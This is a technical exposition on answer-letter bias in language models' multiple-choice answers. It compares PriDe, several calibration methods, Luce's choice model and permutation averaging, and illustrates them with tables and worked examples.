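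Dividing by a prior puts B ahead of A only if the prior's ratio of A to B is larger than the observed ratio. In the default row, the observed ratio is 1.30. Dividing by the question's own prior, which has a ratio of 1.67, reverses the answer, but dividing by the benchmark average, which has a ratio of 1.14, does not.

PriDe also needs the letters' probabilities, which gpt-3.5-turbo did not return. Zheng and colleagues approximated them by sampling 100 answers and counting the letters. Counts are a rough substitute in PriDe because a letter that never appears has an estimated probability of zero, whose logarithm is undefined.

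### Results for 20 models

Zheng and colleagues applied PriDe to the same 20 models and three benchmarks on which they had measured the bias. Before PriDe, the recall spread without worked examples in the prompt averaged about 11 points on ARC-Challenge and 13 on CommonsenseQA. The table gives the average changes in percentage points. A negative change in spread means less bias.

| Method | ARC-Challenge spread | ARC-Challenge accuracy | CommonsenseQA spread | CommonsenseQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
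|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriDe, 5% sample | −5.6 | +1.3 | −6.9 | +1.7 | +1.2 |
| PriDe, 40% sample | −7.3 | +2.9 | −8.9 | +4.0 | +2.6 |
| PriDe, 80% sample | −8.5 | +4.9 | −10.7 | +6.6 | +4.1 |
| Averaging over cyclic orderings, all questions | −8.6 | +5.7 | −11.2 | +7.9 | +4.9 |

With a 5% sample, PriDe roughly halves the bias and uses 15 to 20% more computation. Removing the letters from the prompt reduced the spread by a similar amount but lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on ARC-Challenge and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA.

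PriDe improves with larger samples mostly because it averages over orderings for every sampled question, rather than because it estimates the prior better. With an 80% sample, it divides by the global prior on only the remaining 20% of the benchmark.

The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of each part's contribution. On CommonsenseQA, averaging over all orderings gains 7.9 points, so applying it to 5% of the questions should contribute about 0.4 points. PriDe gained 1.7 points, which leaves 1.3 from dividing by the prior on the other 95%, or a gain of about 1.4 points on those questions. The same calculation gives about 1.4 for the 40% and 80% samples. On the other two benchmarks, with a 5% sample, dividing by the prior gains about one point. Division therefore improves accuracy only slightly. Averaging improves it by five to eight points but takes several times as much computation.

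With five worked examples in the prompt, the models started with less bias, and PriDe's effect was smaller. The 5% version reduced the spread by 3.7 points on ARC-Challenge and 5.6 on CommonsenseQA, and accuracy rose by 0.7 and 1.1 points.

Individual models differ widely from these averages. The next table gives results for some of them on MMLU without worked examples. Each cell lists the recall spread, then the accuracy.

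| Model | Uncorrected | PriDe, 5% sample | Averaging over cyclic orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama-2-7B | 23.0 / 35.8 | 5.5 / 40.2 | 6.1 / 46.6 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 12.4 / 51.5 | 1.7 / 51.8 | 4.7 / 53.7 |
| llama-30B | 8.5 / 53.1 | 3.6 / 54.0 | 3.2 / 57.2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 5.5 / 67.2 | 2.8 / 68.0 | 1.1 / 69.8 |
| llama-2-chat-70B | 12.8 / 59.4 | 9.0 / 60.2 | 2.5 / 62.1 |
| vicuna-v1.3-33B | 8.2 / 57.0 | 7.0 / 57.6 | 2.2 / 60.6 |
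| llama-2-70B | 4.1 / 64.0 | 5.7 / 64.3 | 2.5 / 66.6 |

PriDe removed most of the bias in falcon-inst-40B and evened out its recalls better than full averaging did. But accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, so evening out recalls doesn't necessarily produce many more correct answers. PriDe removed little of the bias in llama-2-chat-70B and vicuna-v1.3-33B, and it made llama-2-70B slightly more biased. When a model has little bias, an error in the global prior can outweigh the benefit of the correction.

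Zheng and colleagues also compared the estimated priors with the recalls before correction. A letter with a high prior should have a high recall, because the model chooses it readily when it is correct. They found a strong correlation for most models and a moderate one for three, including vicuna-v1.3-33B. For some models, such as llama-7B, the prior and the recalls ranked the letters in the same order but differed in scale. Zheng and colleagues suggest the two would match only if the model's probabilities were well calibrated, and they leave the question open.

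### Which answers change

Zheng and colleagues compared each model's answers to individual MMLU questions before and after dividing by the prior, excluding the 5% of questions used to estimate it. The last two columns give the average probability of the model's original answer.

| Model | Answers that changed | Of these, wrong to correct | Of these, correct to wrong | Original confidence, changed answers | Original confidence, all answers |
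|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-2-7B | 37.2% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| llama-30B | 11.8% | 31.4% | 25.2% | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| llama-2-70B | 9.7% | 31.8% | 30.3% | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4.0% | 40.8% | 34.5% | 0.46 | 0.86 |

The remaining changes replaced one wrong answer with another. For all 20 models, more answers went from wrong to correct than from correct to wrong, but the difference was usually small. PriDe changed about one in ten of llama-2-70B's answers, and its gains and losses almost cancelled out.

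The model tended to have little confidence in the answers that changed. Zheng and colleagues say this is because a letter preference has the most influence when the model is uncertain. That is plausible, but dividing by a fixed prior would produce the same pattern even if the explanation were wrong. With a prior of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the largest ratio between two letters is 2.5, so the correction can never displace an option that has more than 2.5 times the probability of each rival. A moderate prior therefore cannot change a model's confident answers, whether or not the letter preference influenced them.

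The replacement was usually the model's original second choice, especially for the larger models. It was the second choice for about three quarters of llama-30B's changed answers and nearly all of gpt-3.5-turbo's. But more than half of the smaller llama-2-7B's replacements had originally ranked third or fourth.

### Newer models and other kinds of bias

PriDe's original tests used models from 2023. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared PriDe with several later methods on three newer models. They asked every question in all 24 orderings of its options and measured *consistency*, the share of orderings in which a model chose the answer content it chose most often for that question. The benchmarks were ARC-Challenge, GPQA (very difficult science questions) and TinyMMLU (a small subset of MMLU). The table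 gives consistency before and after PriDe, in per cent.

| Model | GPQA | ARC-Challenge | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.0 → 49.1 | 82.5 → 83.0 | 68.9 → 69.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.2 → 56.9 | 94.7 → 94.9 | 79.6 → 79.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.9 → 73.1 | 97.2 → 97.4 | 86.0 → 84.1 |

PriDe made answers more consistent on GPQA but barely changed consistency on the other two benchmarks. If the factorization held exactly and every question had the same letter prior, dividing by that prior would raise consistency to 100%, apart from ties. Accuracy rose in all nine comparisons, by 0.7 to 9.3 points.

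The same study tested models as judges that choose the better of two answers, and counted a judgment as consistent if the model chose the same answer in both orders. PriDe raised Llama-3.1-8B's consistency from 25.2% to 46.2% on the MT-Bench comparisons but lowered it from 34.8% to 16.2% on the JudgeBench comparisons.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues object that methods like PriDe adjust a model's output without correcting the cause of the bias. They instead train the model, rewarding it when it chooses the same content in different orderings. This raised consistency on TinyMMLU to between 82% and 92% for the three models. The training method is their own, so they have an interest in the comparison. Unlike PriDe, it requires access to the model's parameters.

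PriDe also does not correct bias that comes from the options' content. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) examines language models' preference for well-known people, places and things. On questions from MuSiQue, which require combining several facts, PriDe corrected this preference much less well than a method that accounts for each option's popularity.

Dividing out the letter prior does not remove a preference for a famous name, because that preference moves with the name from letter to letter and so stays in the content term. The content term includes everything that moves with the content, which may include familiarity as well as an assessment of whether the option is correct.

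### Luce's biased choice model

The factorization has the same form as a model that psychologists developed for human responses. In an *identification experiment*, a person sees one item from a known set, such as a letter flashed briefly on a screen, and has to name it. Researchers record the results in a *confusion matrix*, with a row for each item shown and a column for each response. If people often respond "E" when the letter is F, the two letters may look alike, or people may tend to say "E" whatever the letter is.

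R. Duncan Luce, an American mathematical psychologist, proposed a way to separate these explanations in 1963. His *biased choice model*, also known as the similarity choice model, gives the probability of response j to item i as

P(j | i) = b(j) · s(i, j) / Σₖ b(k) · s(i, k)

Here b(j) is the person's bias towards response j, and s(i, j) is the similarity between items i and j. The bias is the same whichever item appears. Similarity is symmetric, so E resembles F as much as F resembles E, and each item has a similarity of 1 to itself.

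PriDe has the same form as the similarity choice model, which describes confusion matrices. Both models multiply the evidence for each response by a bias, then divide by the total to get probabilities. PriDe's letter prior corresponds to the response bias, its content term to similarity, and each ordering of the options to a row of the confusion matrix.

Writing the observed probabilities as a product isn't enough alone to separate bias from evidence, because for any set of biases, some set of similarities reproduces those probabilities exactly. Luce's model prevents this by requiring similarity to be symmetric, and PriDe by requiring each option's content to keep the same weight when it moves to another letter.

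These restrictions have consequences that researchers can test. For any three items, Luce's model implies

P(2 | 1) · P(3 | 2) · P(1 | 3) = P(1 | 2) · P(2 | 3) · P(3 | 1)

This property is called *quasi-symmetry*. The individual confusions need not be symmetric, because the biases differ, but both products contain the same biases and similarities.

The constructed example has the same property. Multiplying the probabilities of B with the contents in the order x, y, z, of C in the order y, z, x, and of A in the order z, x, y gives 0.386 × 0.197 × 0.339, or about 0.026. The matching product uses A in the order y, z, x, B in the order z, x, y, and C in the order x, y, z, and is 0.634 × 0.356 × 0.114, also about 0.026. Each product includes every letter and every content once, so the two must be equal if the factorization holds, but they could differ for a real model.

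De Soete (1984), in *On the Validity of Luce's Similarity Choice Model for Confusion Data*, tested the model's assumptions on ten published human confusion matrices. He found systematic violations of quasi-symmetry and concluded that the model is not universally applicable. The assumption that bias and evidence can be separated in this way is therefore an empirical claim that can be wrong, though his results don't show that PriDe's factorization fails for language models.

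In a later study of letter recognition, *Alphabetic letter identification*, Mueller and Weidemann (2012) estimated bias and similarity together with how easy each letter is to see (*perceivability*), which Luce's formula leaves out. Changing the *mask*, a pattern that interferes with seeing the letter, changed the estimates of all three factors, although some aspects of similarity stayed the same. The measured bias therefore depended partly on the experimental conditions, whereas PriDe's global prior treats a model's letter preference as constant across a benchmark.

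## Other ways to estimate the letter prior

PriDe estimates the letter prior by asking a question with its options in different orders. Several other methods leave the order alone and estimate the prior from different inputs. Most come from research on classification, where a model reads a text and chooses a label such as "Positive" or "Negative", but they work the same way with answer letters. If p(i | x) is the probability of label i for input x, and π̂(i) is the estimated prior, the corrected probability is

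q(i | x) = (p(i | x) / π̂(i)) / Σⱼ (p(j | x) / π̂(j))

The methods differ mainly in how they obtain π̂. Several have "calibration" in their names, which here means correcting for the model's letter bias rather than matching its confidence to its accuracy.

### Inputs without content

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, proposed *contextual calibration*. They keep the instructions and worked examples in the prompt but replace the text to classify with a *content-free input*, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should then give every label the same probability, so they treat any departure from that as bias:

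π̂(i) = (1/T) Σₜ p(i | eₜ)

Here e₁ to e_T are the content-free inputs. Zhao and colleagues used three: "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a missing word.

In one example, the prompt contained a negative and a positive film review, and GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 0.618 when the next review was "N/A". After the correction, the model labels a real review positive only if "Positive" gets a probability above 0.618, instead of 0.5. With another prompt for the same task, moving this threshold to 0.68 made GPT-3 94% accurate. The model could tell good reviews from bad ones, but its probabilities were all shifted towards "Positive".

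Much of this bias comes from the worked examples in the prompt. GPT-3 tended to repeat labels that appeared often in the prompt or near the end. After three positive example reviews followed by a negative one, its 2.7-billion-parameter version labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. The evaluator therefore has to estimate the bias again whenever the examples change.

The correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on a news-topic task from 43.9% to 73.9% with no worked examples in the prompt, but its effect depends on the content-free input. On film reviews with one worked example, accuracy was 66.5% before correction, 69.1% after correction with "the" and 79.4% after correction with "the man." If the two inputs were equally free of content, they should give the same correction.

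Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, replaced the placeholder with random words from the task's own texts, a method they call *domain-context calibration*. Each random text w has as many words as the average real text, and the estimate averages over 20 of them:

π̂(i) = (1/20) Σₜ p(i | wₜ)

Scrambling the words removes most of a text's meaning but keeps its vocabulary, which can favour a label. On a task of detecting hate speech in tweets, the open model GPT-J favoured neither "hate" nor "neutral" when given random English words. When the random words came from the tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the two classes were nearly equal in size. On three such tweet tasks, GPT-J's average F1 score, with equal weight for each class, was 50.8 before correction. Contextual calibration lowered it to 48.4, and domain-context calibration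 raised it to 64.2.

This effect depends on what the labels mean. When Fei and colleagues renamed the two classes X and Y, it made little difference whether the random words came from the tweets or from English in general. Answer letters are also arbitrary symbols, so a task's vocabulary probably has little effect on a model's preference among them.

### Averages over real inputs

A placeholder can also carry information by accident. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Replacing both with "N/A" makes them identical, which favours the label for a correct answer. Google's PaLM 2-S was 81.2% accurate on this task without calibration, 56.9% with contextual calibration and 65.6% with domain-context calibration.

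Zhou and colleagues use real inputs instead. Their *batch calibration* averages the model's probabilities over M unlabelled questions from the task:

π̂(i) = (1/M) Σₘ p(i | xₘ)

They describe dividing by this average as equivalent to subtracting each label's mean log-probability, although the two can differ slightly. The method needs no extra model runs, because the evaluator already runs the model on these questions. About ten questions gave good results. Over 13 tasks, the method raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4%, whereas contextual calibration lowered it to 62.4% and domain-context calibration to 65.0%.

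In a second version, Zhou and colleagues multiplied the correction by a strength chosen on labelled data, where 0 means no correction and 1 means full correction. This raised average accuracy by only one further point, but accuracy on one task rose from 75.0% to 83.9%. If the batch average measured the bias exactly, full correction should usually work best. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025) study systems that answer questions about images and vary the strength according to the model's confidence.

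### How a base rate can look like a bias

Batch calibration assumes that an unbiased model would use every label equally often on average. As with counting letters, this fails if some labels are correct more often than others. The factorization shows what goes wrong. Taking the logarithm of each letter's probability and averaging over a batch gives

mean of ln p(i | x) = ln π(i) + mean of ln c(content under i) + constant

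The constant is the same for every letter. With PriDe, the middle term is too, because PriDe pairs each option's content with every letter. In a batch with a fixed order, the middle term is larger for letters that often label the correct answer, provided the model can identify that answer. The estimate then combines the letter preference with the *base rate*, which is how often each letter is correct.

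A constructed example with two options shows how this can do harm. The model has no letter preference, and the correct answer is at A for 80 of the 100 questions. The model gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 on easy questions and 0.6 on hard ones, so it answers every question correctly.

| Questions | Number | Probability of A | Probability of A after batch calibration | Answer after calibration |
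|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer A, easy | 40 | 0.90 | 0.83 | A |
| Correct answer A, hard | 40 | 0.60 | 0.45 | B |
| Correct answer B, easy | 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | B |
| Correct answer B, hard | 10 | 0.40 | 0.26 | B |

The average probability of A is 0.65, so batch calibration estimates a preference for A that does not exist. Dividing the probabilities of A and B by 0.65 and 0.35 changes 40 correct answers from A to B, and accuracy falls from 100% to 60%. Averaging log-probabilities instead gives an estimate of 0.69 for A and causes the same 40 errors.

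One way to avoid this is to average the probabilities separately for each correct letter, then average the results. The average probability of A is 0.75 when A is correct and 0.25 when B is correct, which gives the right estimate of 0.5. Another way is to ask every question in both orders. If A gets a probability of 0.9 in one order, it gets 0.1 in the other, so the average is again 0.5.

Balancing the classes requires an answer key, while reordering requires more model runs. Balancing also assumes that the questions under each letter are similar. Suppose a model with no letter preference gives the right option 0.9 when A is correct but only 0.6 when B is correct, because the questions in the second group are harder. The average probability of A is 0.9 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, so the balanced estimate is 0.65, whereas reordering still gives 0.5. Placing the answers at random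 evens out such differences in a large enough sample, but this isn't possible for yes/no questions, because swapping "yes" and "no" changes the question.

A correction should ignore the base rate of answer letters, because it depends only on how someone arranged the benchmark. When labels have a meaning, however, their base rate can be useful. Fei and colleagues imagine a model that labels patients "sick" or "healthy" and favours "sick" because medical descriptions more often concern people who are ill. If most patients in a clinic really are ill, this preference is a reasonable starting point, and a correction that makes the two labels equally likely discards it.

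### RBCorr and a comparison on Llama 3.1

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, average over real questions but balance the classes. They choose N questions so that each label is correct equally often, then average the log-probabilities:

ln π̂(i) = (1/N) Σₙ ln p(i | xₙ)

Subtracting this average from a label's log-probability is the same as dividing the label's probability by the geometric mean of its probabilities across questions. PriDe also uses a geometric mean, but takes it over several orderings of one question, whereas RBCorr takes it over many questions, each in a single order. Larger samples helped only slightly, and Bhatt and Ivanova settled on 100 questions.

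They compared RBCorr with contextual and batch calibration on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using two worked examples in each prompt. The tests included yes/no questions, SNLI and MultiNLI (which ask whether one sentence follows from another), and four groups of MMLU subjects. For the version without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions), the table gives accuracy before correction and the change in percentage points.

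| Test | Labels | Uncorrected accuracy | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | yes/no | 74.2 | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| bAbI (reading comprehension) | yes/no | 59.0 | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| COMPS (properties of things) | yes/no | 79.0 | +6.9 | +8.5 | +8.0 |
| EWoK (everyday situations) | yes/no | 65.9 | +6.6 | +6.0 | +6.6 |
| SNLI | 0, 1, 2 | 49.0 | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
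| MultiNLI | 0, 1, 2 | 49.2 | +8.7 | +8.8 | +9.9 |
| MMLU humanities | A–D | 52.5 | −10.0 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| MMLU social science | A–D | 69.7 | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| MMLU STEM | A–D | 52.1 | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| MMLU other subjects | A–D | 68.3 | −9.5 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

All three methods help on the yes/no questions, where the model starts with a strong preference. Bhatt and Ivanova measure bias as the share of answers that would have to move to another label to make the distribution even. On bAbI, this share was 41% for Llama, which means it gave one of the two answers 91% of the time. Since "yes" and "no" were correct equally often, the highest accuracy it could reach this way was 59%. Llama scored 59%, so all its errors came from giving the favoured answer too often. RBCorr reduced the bias to about 1% and raised accuracy to 87.9%.

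On MMLU, the model was much less biased before correction, and there was little accuracy to recover. On the STEM subjects, RBCorr reduced the bias from 15% to 4%, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. On social science, where the bias started at only 4%, both RBCorr and batch calibration raised it to about 8%.

Contextual calibration introduced a large new bias on MMLU. In the humanities, the share of answers that would have to move rose from 13% to 53%. Bhatt and Ivanova do not explain this. The cause may be that a placeholder gives the model no real options to compare, so other parts of the prompt, such as the letters in the worked examples, influence its answer more than they do with a real question. The instruction-tuned version of Llama lost much less accuracy, between 0.3 and 1.7 points.

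The comparison provides little evidence about the base-rate problem, because Bhatt and Ivanova balanced the correct labels in every test. Balancing them removes batch calibration's main weakness and may explain why its results are usually close to RBCorr's. RBCorr's balanced sample could matter more on unbalanced tests.

Bhatt and Ivanova also compared RBCorr with the published PriDe results for four Llama 2 models on MMLU. RBCorr reduced the recall spread more on two of the models, and PriDe reduced it more on the other two. Unlike PriDe, RBCorr needs a labelled sample but no extra model runs.

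Ok and colleagues made a broader comparison of PriDe with a variant of batch calibration that divides by the mean letter probability. They used benchmarks with at least three options and estimated both priors from the same 5% of each benchmark's questions. The average gap in accuracy between the best and worst letter fell from 16.7 points to 9.6 with PriDe and 8.2 with the batch variant. Both methods raised accuracy by half a point. Applying batch calibration after PriDe evened out the models' use of letters only slightly more than batch calibration alone did, which suggests that the two methods remove much the same preference.

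### When content-free estimates do harm

Llama's losses on MMLU are part of a wider pattern. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) tested ten models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Contextual calibration improved performance little or not at all, and it made the bias of instruction-tuned models considerably worse. Domain-context calibration often helped when the prompt contained few or no worked examples, but it mostly failed for instruction-tuned models given eight or more.

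Reif and Schwartz suggest that placeholders and random words are too different from the carefully written inputs that models see during instruction tuning. This may be part of the explanation, but it does not fit the results for Llama 3.1 on MMLU, where the version without instruction tuning lost far more accuracy.

Their own method, *leave-one-out calibration*, uses the worked examples in the prompt as test inputs. For each example, they remove it from the prompt, so that the model cannot copy its answer, and then ask the model to label it. To keep an uneven set of examples from distorting the estimate, they average within each correct label first:

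π̂(i) = (1/n) Σₗ (mean of p(i | x) over the examples with correct label l)

Here n is the number of labels. With 8 or 16 examples, this reduced bias and improved performance much more than either content-free method. With four examples, it was often about as good as the better of the two. Even after this correction, accuracy still differed considerably between labels.

### What each estimate measures

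These methods can't all have measured the same thing. On MMLU, dividing by the content-free estimate lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about 10 points or more, while dividing by the batch or RBCorr estimate changed it by less than one point. If the model had one fixed letter prior and every method measured it, the estimates would agree apart from sampling error.

| Method | Input | What the estimate contains |
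|---|---|---|
| PriDe | The same questions in several orders | The average letter preference on real questions, if the factorization holds |
| Contextual calibration | A placeholder | The effect of the prompt and label names, and the model's response to the placeholder |
| Domain-context calibration | Random words from the task | The same effects of the prompt and label names, and associations between the task's vocabulary and the labels |
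| Batch calibration | Unlabelled questions | The average preference on real questions, and the base rate as far as the model recognises correct answers |
| RBCorr | Questions with balanced correct labels | The average preference, and any difference in difficulty between the groups of questions |
| Leave-one-out calibration | The prompt's worked examples | Much the same as RBCorr, but estimated from very few inputs |

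Content-free estimates are the least trustworthy for correcting answers to real multiple-choice questions, because they assume that a model's letter preference stays the same when the question is removed. Contextual calibration's results on MMLU contradict that assumption for at least one model. PriDe protects best against uneven answer placement, and batch calibration is a substitute that takes little compute when correct answers are spread evenly over the letters.

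Even a good estimate applies only to a particular model, prompt and set of questions. Bhatt and Ivanova found that their corrections rarely worked as well when any of these changed. Reif and Schwartz gave Llama 2 7B five sets of eight worked examples for each task and measured how far its average label probabilities were from equal. Averaged across tasks, this distance was 0.024 with the set that produced the least bias and 0.119 with the set that produced the most.

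PriDe's global prior, batch calibration and RBCorr all average over questions, so agreement between them doesn't show that the preference is the same on every question. If a model favoured A on half of the questions and D equally strongly on the other half, dividing by the average would lower the probabilities of both letters on every question, including the letter the model didn't favour on that question.

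## Averaging over orderings instead of dividing by a prior

In *permutation averaging*, the evaluator asks the same question with the options in several orders, then combines the probabilities that each option's content receives into a single number. Unlike the methods described so far, this does not require estimating a letter prior and dividing by it. If every option's content appears under every letter equally often, the model's preferred letter helps them all equally. PriDe already does this for its small sample of questions. Doing it for every question improves accuracy more than dividing by a prior but multiplies the number of model runs.

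### How many orderings to use

Let p(k | I) be the probability that content k receives in ordering I, under whichever letter labels it there. The basic method takes the arithmetic mean over a set S of orderings:

q(k) = (1/|S|) Σ p(k | I)

The cost depends on the set. These are the model runs needed per question:

| Options | All n! orderings | Cyclic orderings | One ordering and its reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
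| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 10 | 2 |

Zheng and colleagues mostly used the cyclic orderings, and other sets that pair each letter with each content exactly once gave them similar results.

Smaller sets of orderings have weaknesses. In the cyclic orderings of the radiator question, "light" comes directly after "heat" three times out of four, so any effect of that pairing stays in the average. The average also depends on the benchmark's original order, because the 24 orderings of four options fall into six groups of four rotations, and each group can give a different result. Only averaging over all 24 rules out this dependence. In tests by Ok and colleagues with all 24 orderings, about one in ten questions that got the same answer throughout the cyclic set got a different one within another balanced set of four.

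Averaging over an ordering and its reversal takes only two runs, but with four options the two orderings aren't a balanced set, so part of a letter preference can remain.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

The three-option example used to derive PriDe has a letter prior of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a content term of 0.35 for x, 0.45 for y and 0.20 for z. Here are its probabilities again, this time arranged by content:

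| Contents under A, B, C | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 0.500 | 0.386 | 0.114 |
| z, x, y | 0.356 | 0.305 | 0.339 |
| y, z, x | 0.197 | 0.634 | 0.169 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.351 | 0.442 | 0.207 |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 0.350 | 0.450 | 0.200 |

Both means favour y, although the model chooses x in two of the three orderings. The geometric mean returns the content term exactly, for the same reason that PriDe recovers the prior. Each content meets every letter once, so the letter prior adds the same total to the logarithms of every content:

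Σ ln p(k | I) = n · ln c(k) + constant

The same set of model runs therefore gives both the letter prior, from the geometric mean for each letter, and the content term, from the geometric mean for each answer's content.

The arithmetic mean is close to the content term but slightly flatter. Using all six orderings doesn't fix this, since it gives the same figures to three decimal places. A stronger letter preference flattens the mean further. With a prior of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 and the same content term, the arithmetic mean over the cyclic orderings is 0.343, 0.365 and 0.292, which nearly hides the model's preference for y. The geometric mean is still 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20.

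The arithmetic mean over the cyclic orderings can rank two nearly tied contents wrongly, because each content keeps the same neighbours. For example, with a prior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and content terms of 0.398, 0.402 and 0.200, the mean is 0.391 for the first content and 0.390 for the second, although the second has the larger content term. If the factorization holds, the arithmetic mean over all n! orderings always ranks the contents correctly.

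Zheng and colleagues saw this flattening in real models, where cyclic averaging made the probabilities noticeably more even than those of a single prompt. It also changed some high-confidence answers, which PriDe seldom did, and it more often promoted the option that the model had originally ranked last. They suggest that each ordering works like a separate expert and that the average is a more deliberate, moderately confident judgment. This justification differs from removing a letter prior, because pooling experts can help even if they don't share one bias.

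### An average exists even when the factorization fails

Like PriDe's formula for the prior, both means give a result even for probabilities that don't fit the factorization, as in this constructed example:

| Contents under A, B, C | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| z, x, y | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| y, z, x | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
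| Geometric mean, rescaled | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.07 |

The arithmetic mean narrowly favours x, while the geometric mean strongly favours y because a single probability of 0.01 pulls x down. When the factorization holds, there is a reason to trust the geometric mean, since it recovers the content term. Here there is no content term to recover, and the probabilities themselves don't show which mean is better. (With two options in both orders, the two means always choose the same content, though they can give it different probabilities.)

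If we instead divide each row of the same numbers by the prior that PriDe would estimate from them, the answer is x in the first ordering and y in the other two. That the orderings still disagree suggests that something is wrong with PriDe's model of how letter and content combine. Averaging doesn't show this disagreement because it gives one answer for the whole set.

An average over all orderings therefore has no order effects, whatever the model does. If a model gave the first line 0.7, the second 0.2 and the third 0.1 regardless of the text, each answer would average one third, a number that doesn't depend on the order but also contains no information about the answer's content. Agreement across orderings is evidence about a model only if the method of combining the probabilities doesn't guarantee it.

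### What a reversal cancels

Wei and colleagues proposed the two-run version. They multiply each content's probability in the original order by its probability in the reversed order, then choose the content with the largest product. Ok and colleagues call this the *reversal product*. It ranks the contents the same way as the geometric mean of the two probabilities. Getting a probability rather than a choice requires taking the square root of each product before rescaling, because otherwise the content term enters twice and the result is too confident.

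Reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C. An answer listed under A in the first prompt is therefore listed under D in the second, and the model's preferences for both letters affect its combined score. Ok and colleagues work out the effect of this when the preference adds a fixed amount to each letter's logit. The last column of the table averages each letter's preference with that of the letter it swaps with.

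| Type of preference | A, B, C, D before | A, B, C, D after |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decline from A to D | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Outer letters over inner ones | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| A alone | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

In the first row, an answer that gains 3 under A loses 3 under D, and one that gains 1 under B loses 1 under C, so averaging removes the preference. In the second row, an answer gains 1 under both A and D, or loses 1 under both B and C, so averaging leaves the preference unchanged. A preference for A alone combines both patterns. Averaging reduces A's advantage over B from 4 to 2, but gives D the same advantage.

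To check this on real outputs, Ok and colleagues added preferences of known shape to the logits that 41 models had produced on MMLU. A front-to-back preference changed none of the reversal product's answers, while an outer-versus-inner preference remained almost in full. PriDe, with its prior re-estimated, largely removed every shape they tried. The test confirms the arithmetic for added preferences but doesn't show that models' own preferences are additive.

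Those preferences appear to combine a part that cancels when averaged over an ordering and its reverse with a part that survives. On benchmarks with four options, the surviving part had on average about half the standard deviation of the whole preference. Averaging over a pair of mirrored orderings therefore removes only part of the letter bias, though it takes little compute.

### Stable answers that are wrong

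Wei and colleagues found that multiplying the probabilities from the two orderings raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on six benchmarks by 2.3 to 4.6 points over the average accuracy of the two orderings used separately.

Ok and colleagues also included the reversal product in their comparison of prior corrections. In the table, the accuracy range is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst letters. A rank reversal occurs when two models swap places in accuracy from one cyclic ordering to another. A question is *stable but wrong* if the model chooses the same wrong content in every cyclic ordering.

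| Method | Accuracy range (points) | Model pairs with a rank reversal | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in stable but wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

The two methods narrow the accuracy range by similar amounts, but only the reversal product makes the ranking of models more stable. They also work well together because PriDe removes the outer-versus-inner preferences that a reversal does not.

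The last column shows the drawback. With the reversal product, the model stopped changing its answer across the cyclic orderings on 15.9% of all questions and started on 0.9%. On about 39% of the questions where it stopped, it settled on the content of a wrong option. Average accuracy can still rise, because a question answered correctly in one of four orderings counts as a quarter of a correct answer. Settling on a wrong option loses that quarter, while settling on the right one gains three quarters.

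For nine in ten of the newly stable but wrong answers, the model had already chosen that content more often than any other across the cyclic orderings and their reversals. In about 38% of cases, the model had been wrong in every cyclic ordering, switching only between wrong options. Averaging usually makes an existing tendency consistent, whether right or wrong. It also removes a useful warning, because an answer that changes with the order often indicates that two options were nearly tied.

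### Reusing computation across orderings

Guda and colleagues reduce the computation needed to average over many orderings. They call their method majority voting, but it takes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities rather than counting answers.

Their saving comes from the fact that the question stands before the options and doesn't change. As a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token in a *key-value cache*. In the models they studied, a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the stored results for the question are the same in every ordering. The evaluator can compute them once and process only the options again. If the question has Q tokens (including any background text), the options have O tokens, and there are k orderings, the share of tokens saved is

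(k − 1) · Q / (k · (Q + O))

With 40 tokens in the question, 40 in the options and 24 orderings, the saving is 48%. It cannot exceed the question's share of the prompt, so it is largest for questions that follow a long passage.

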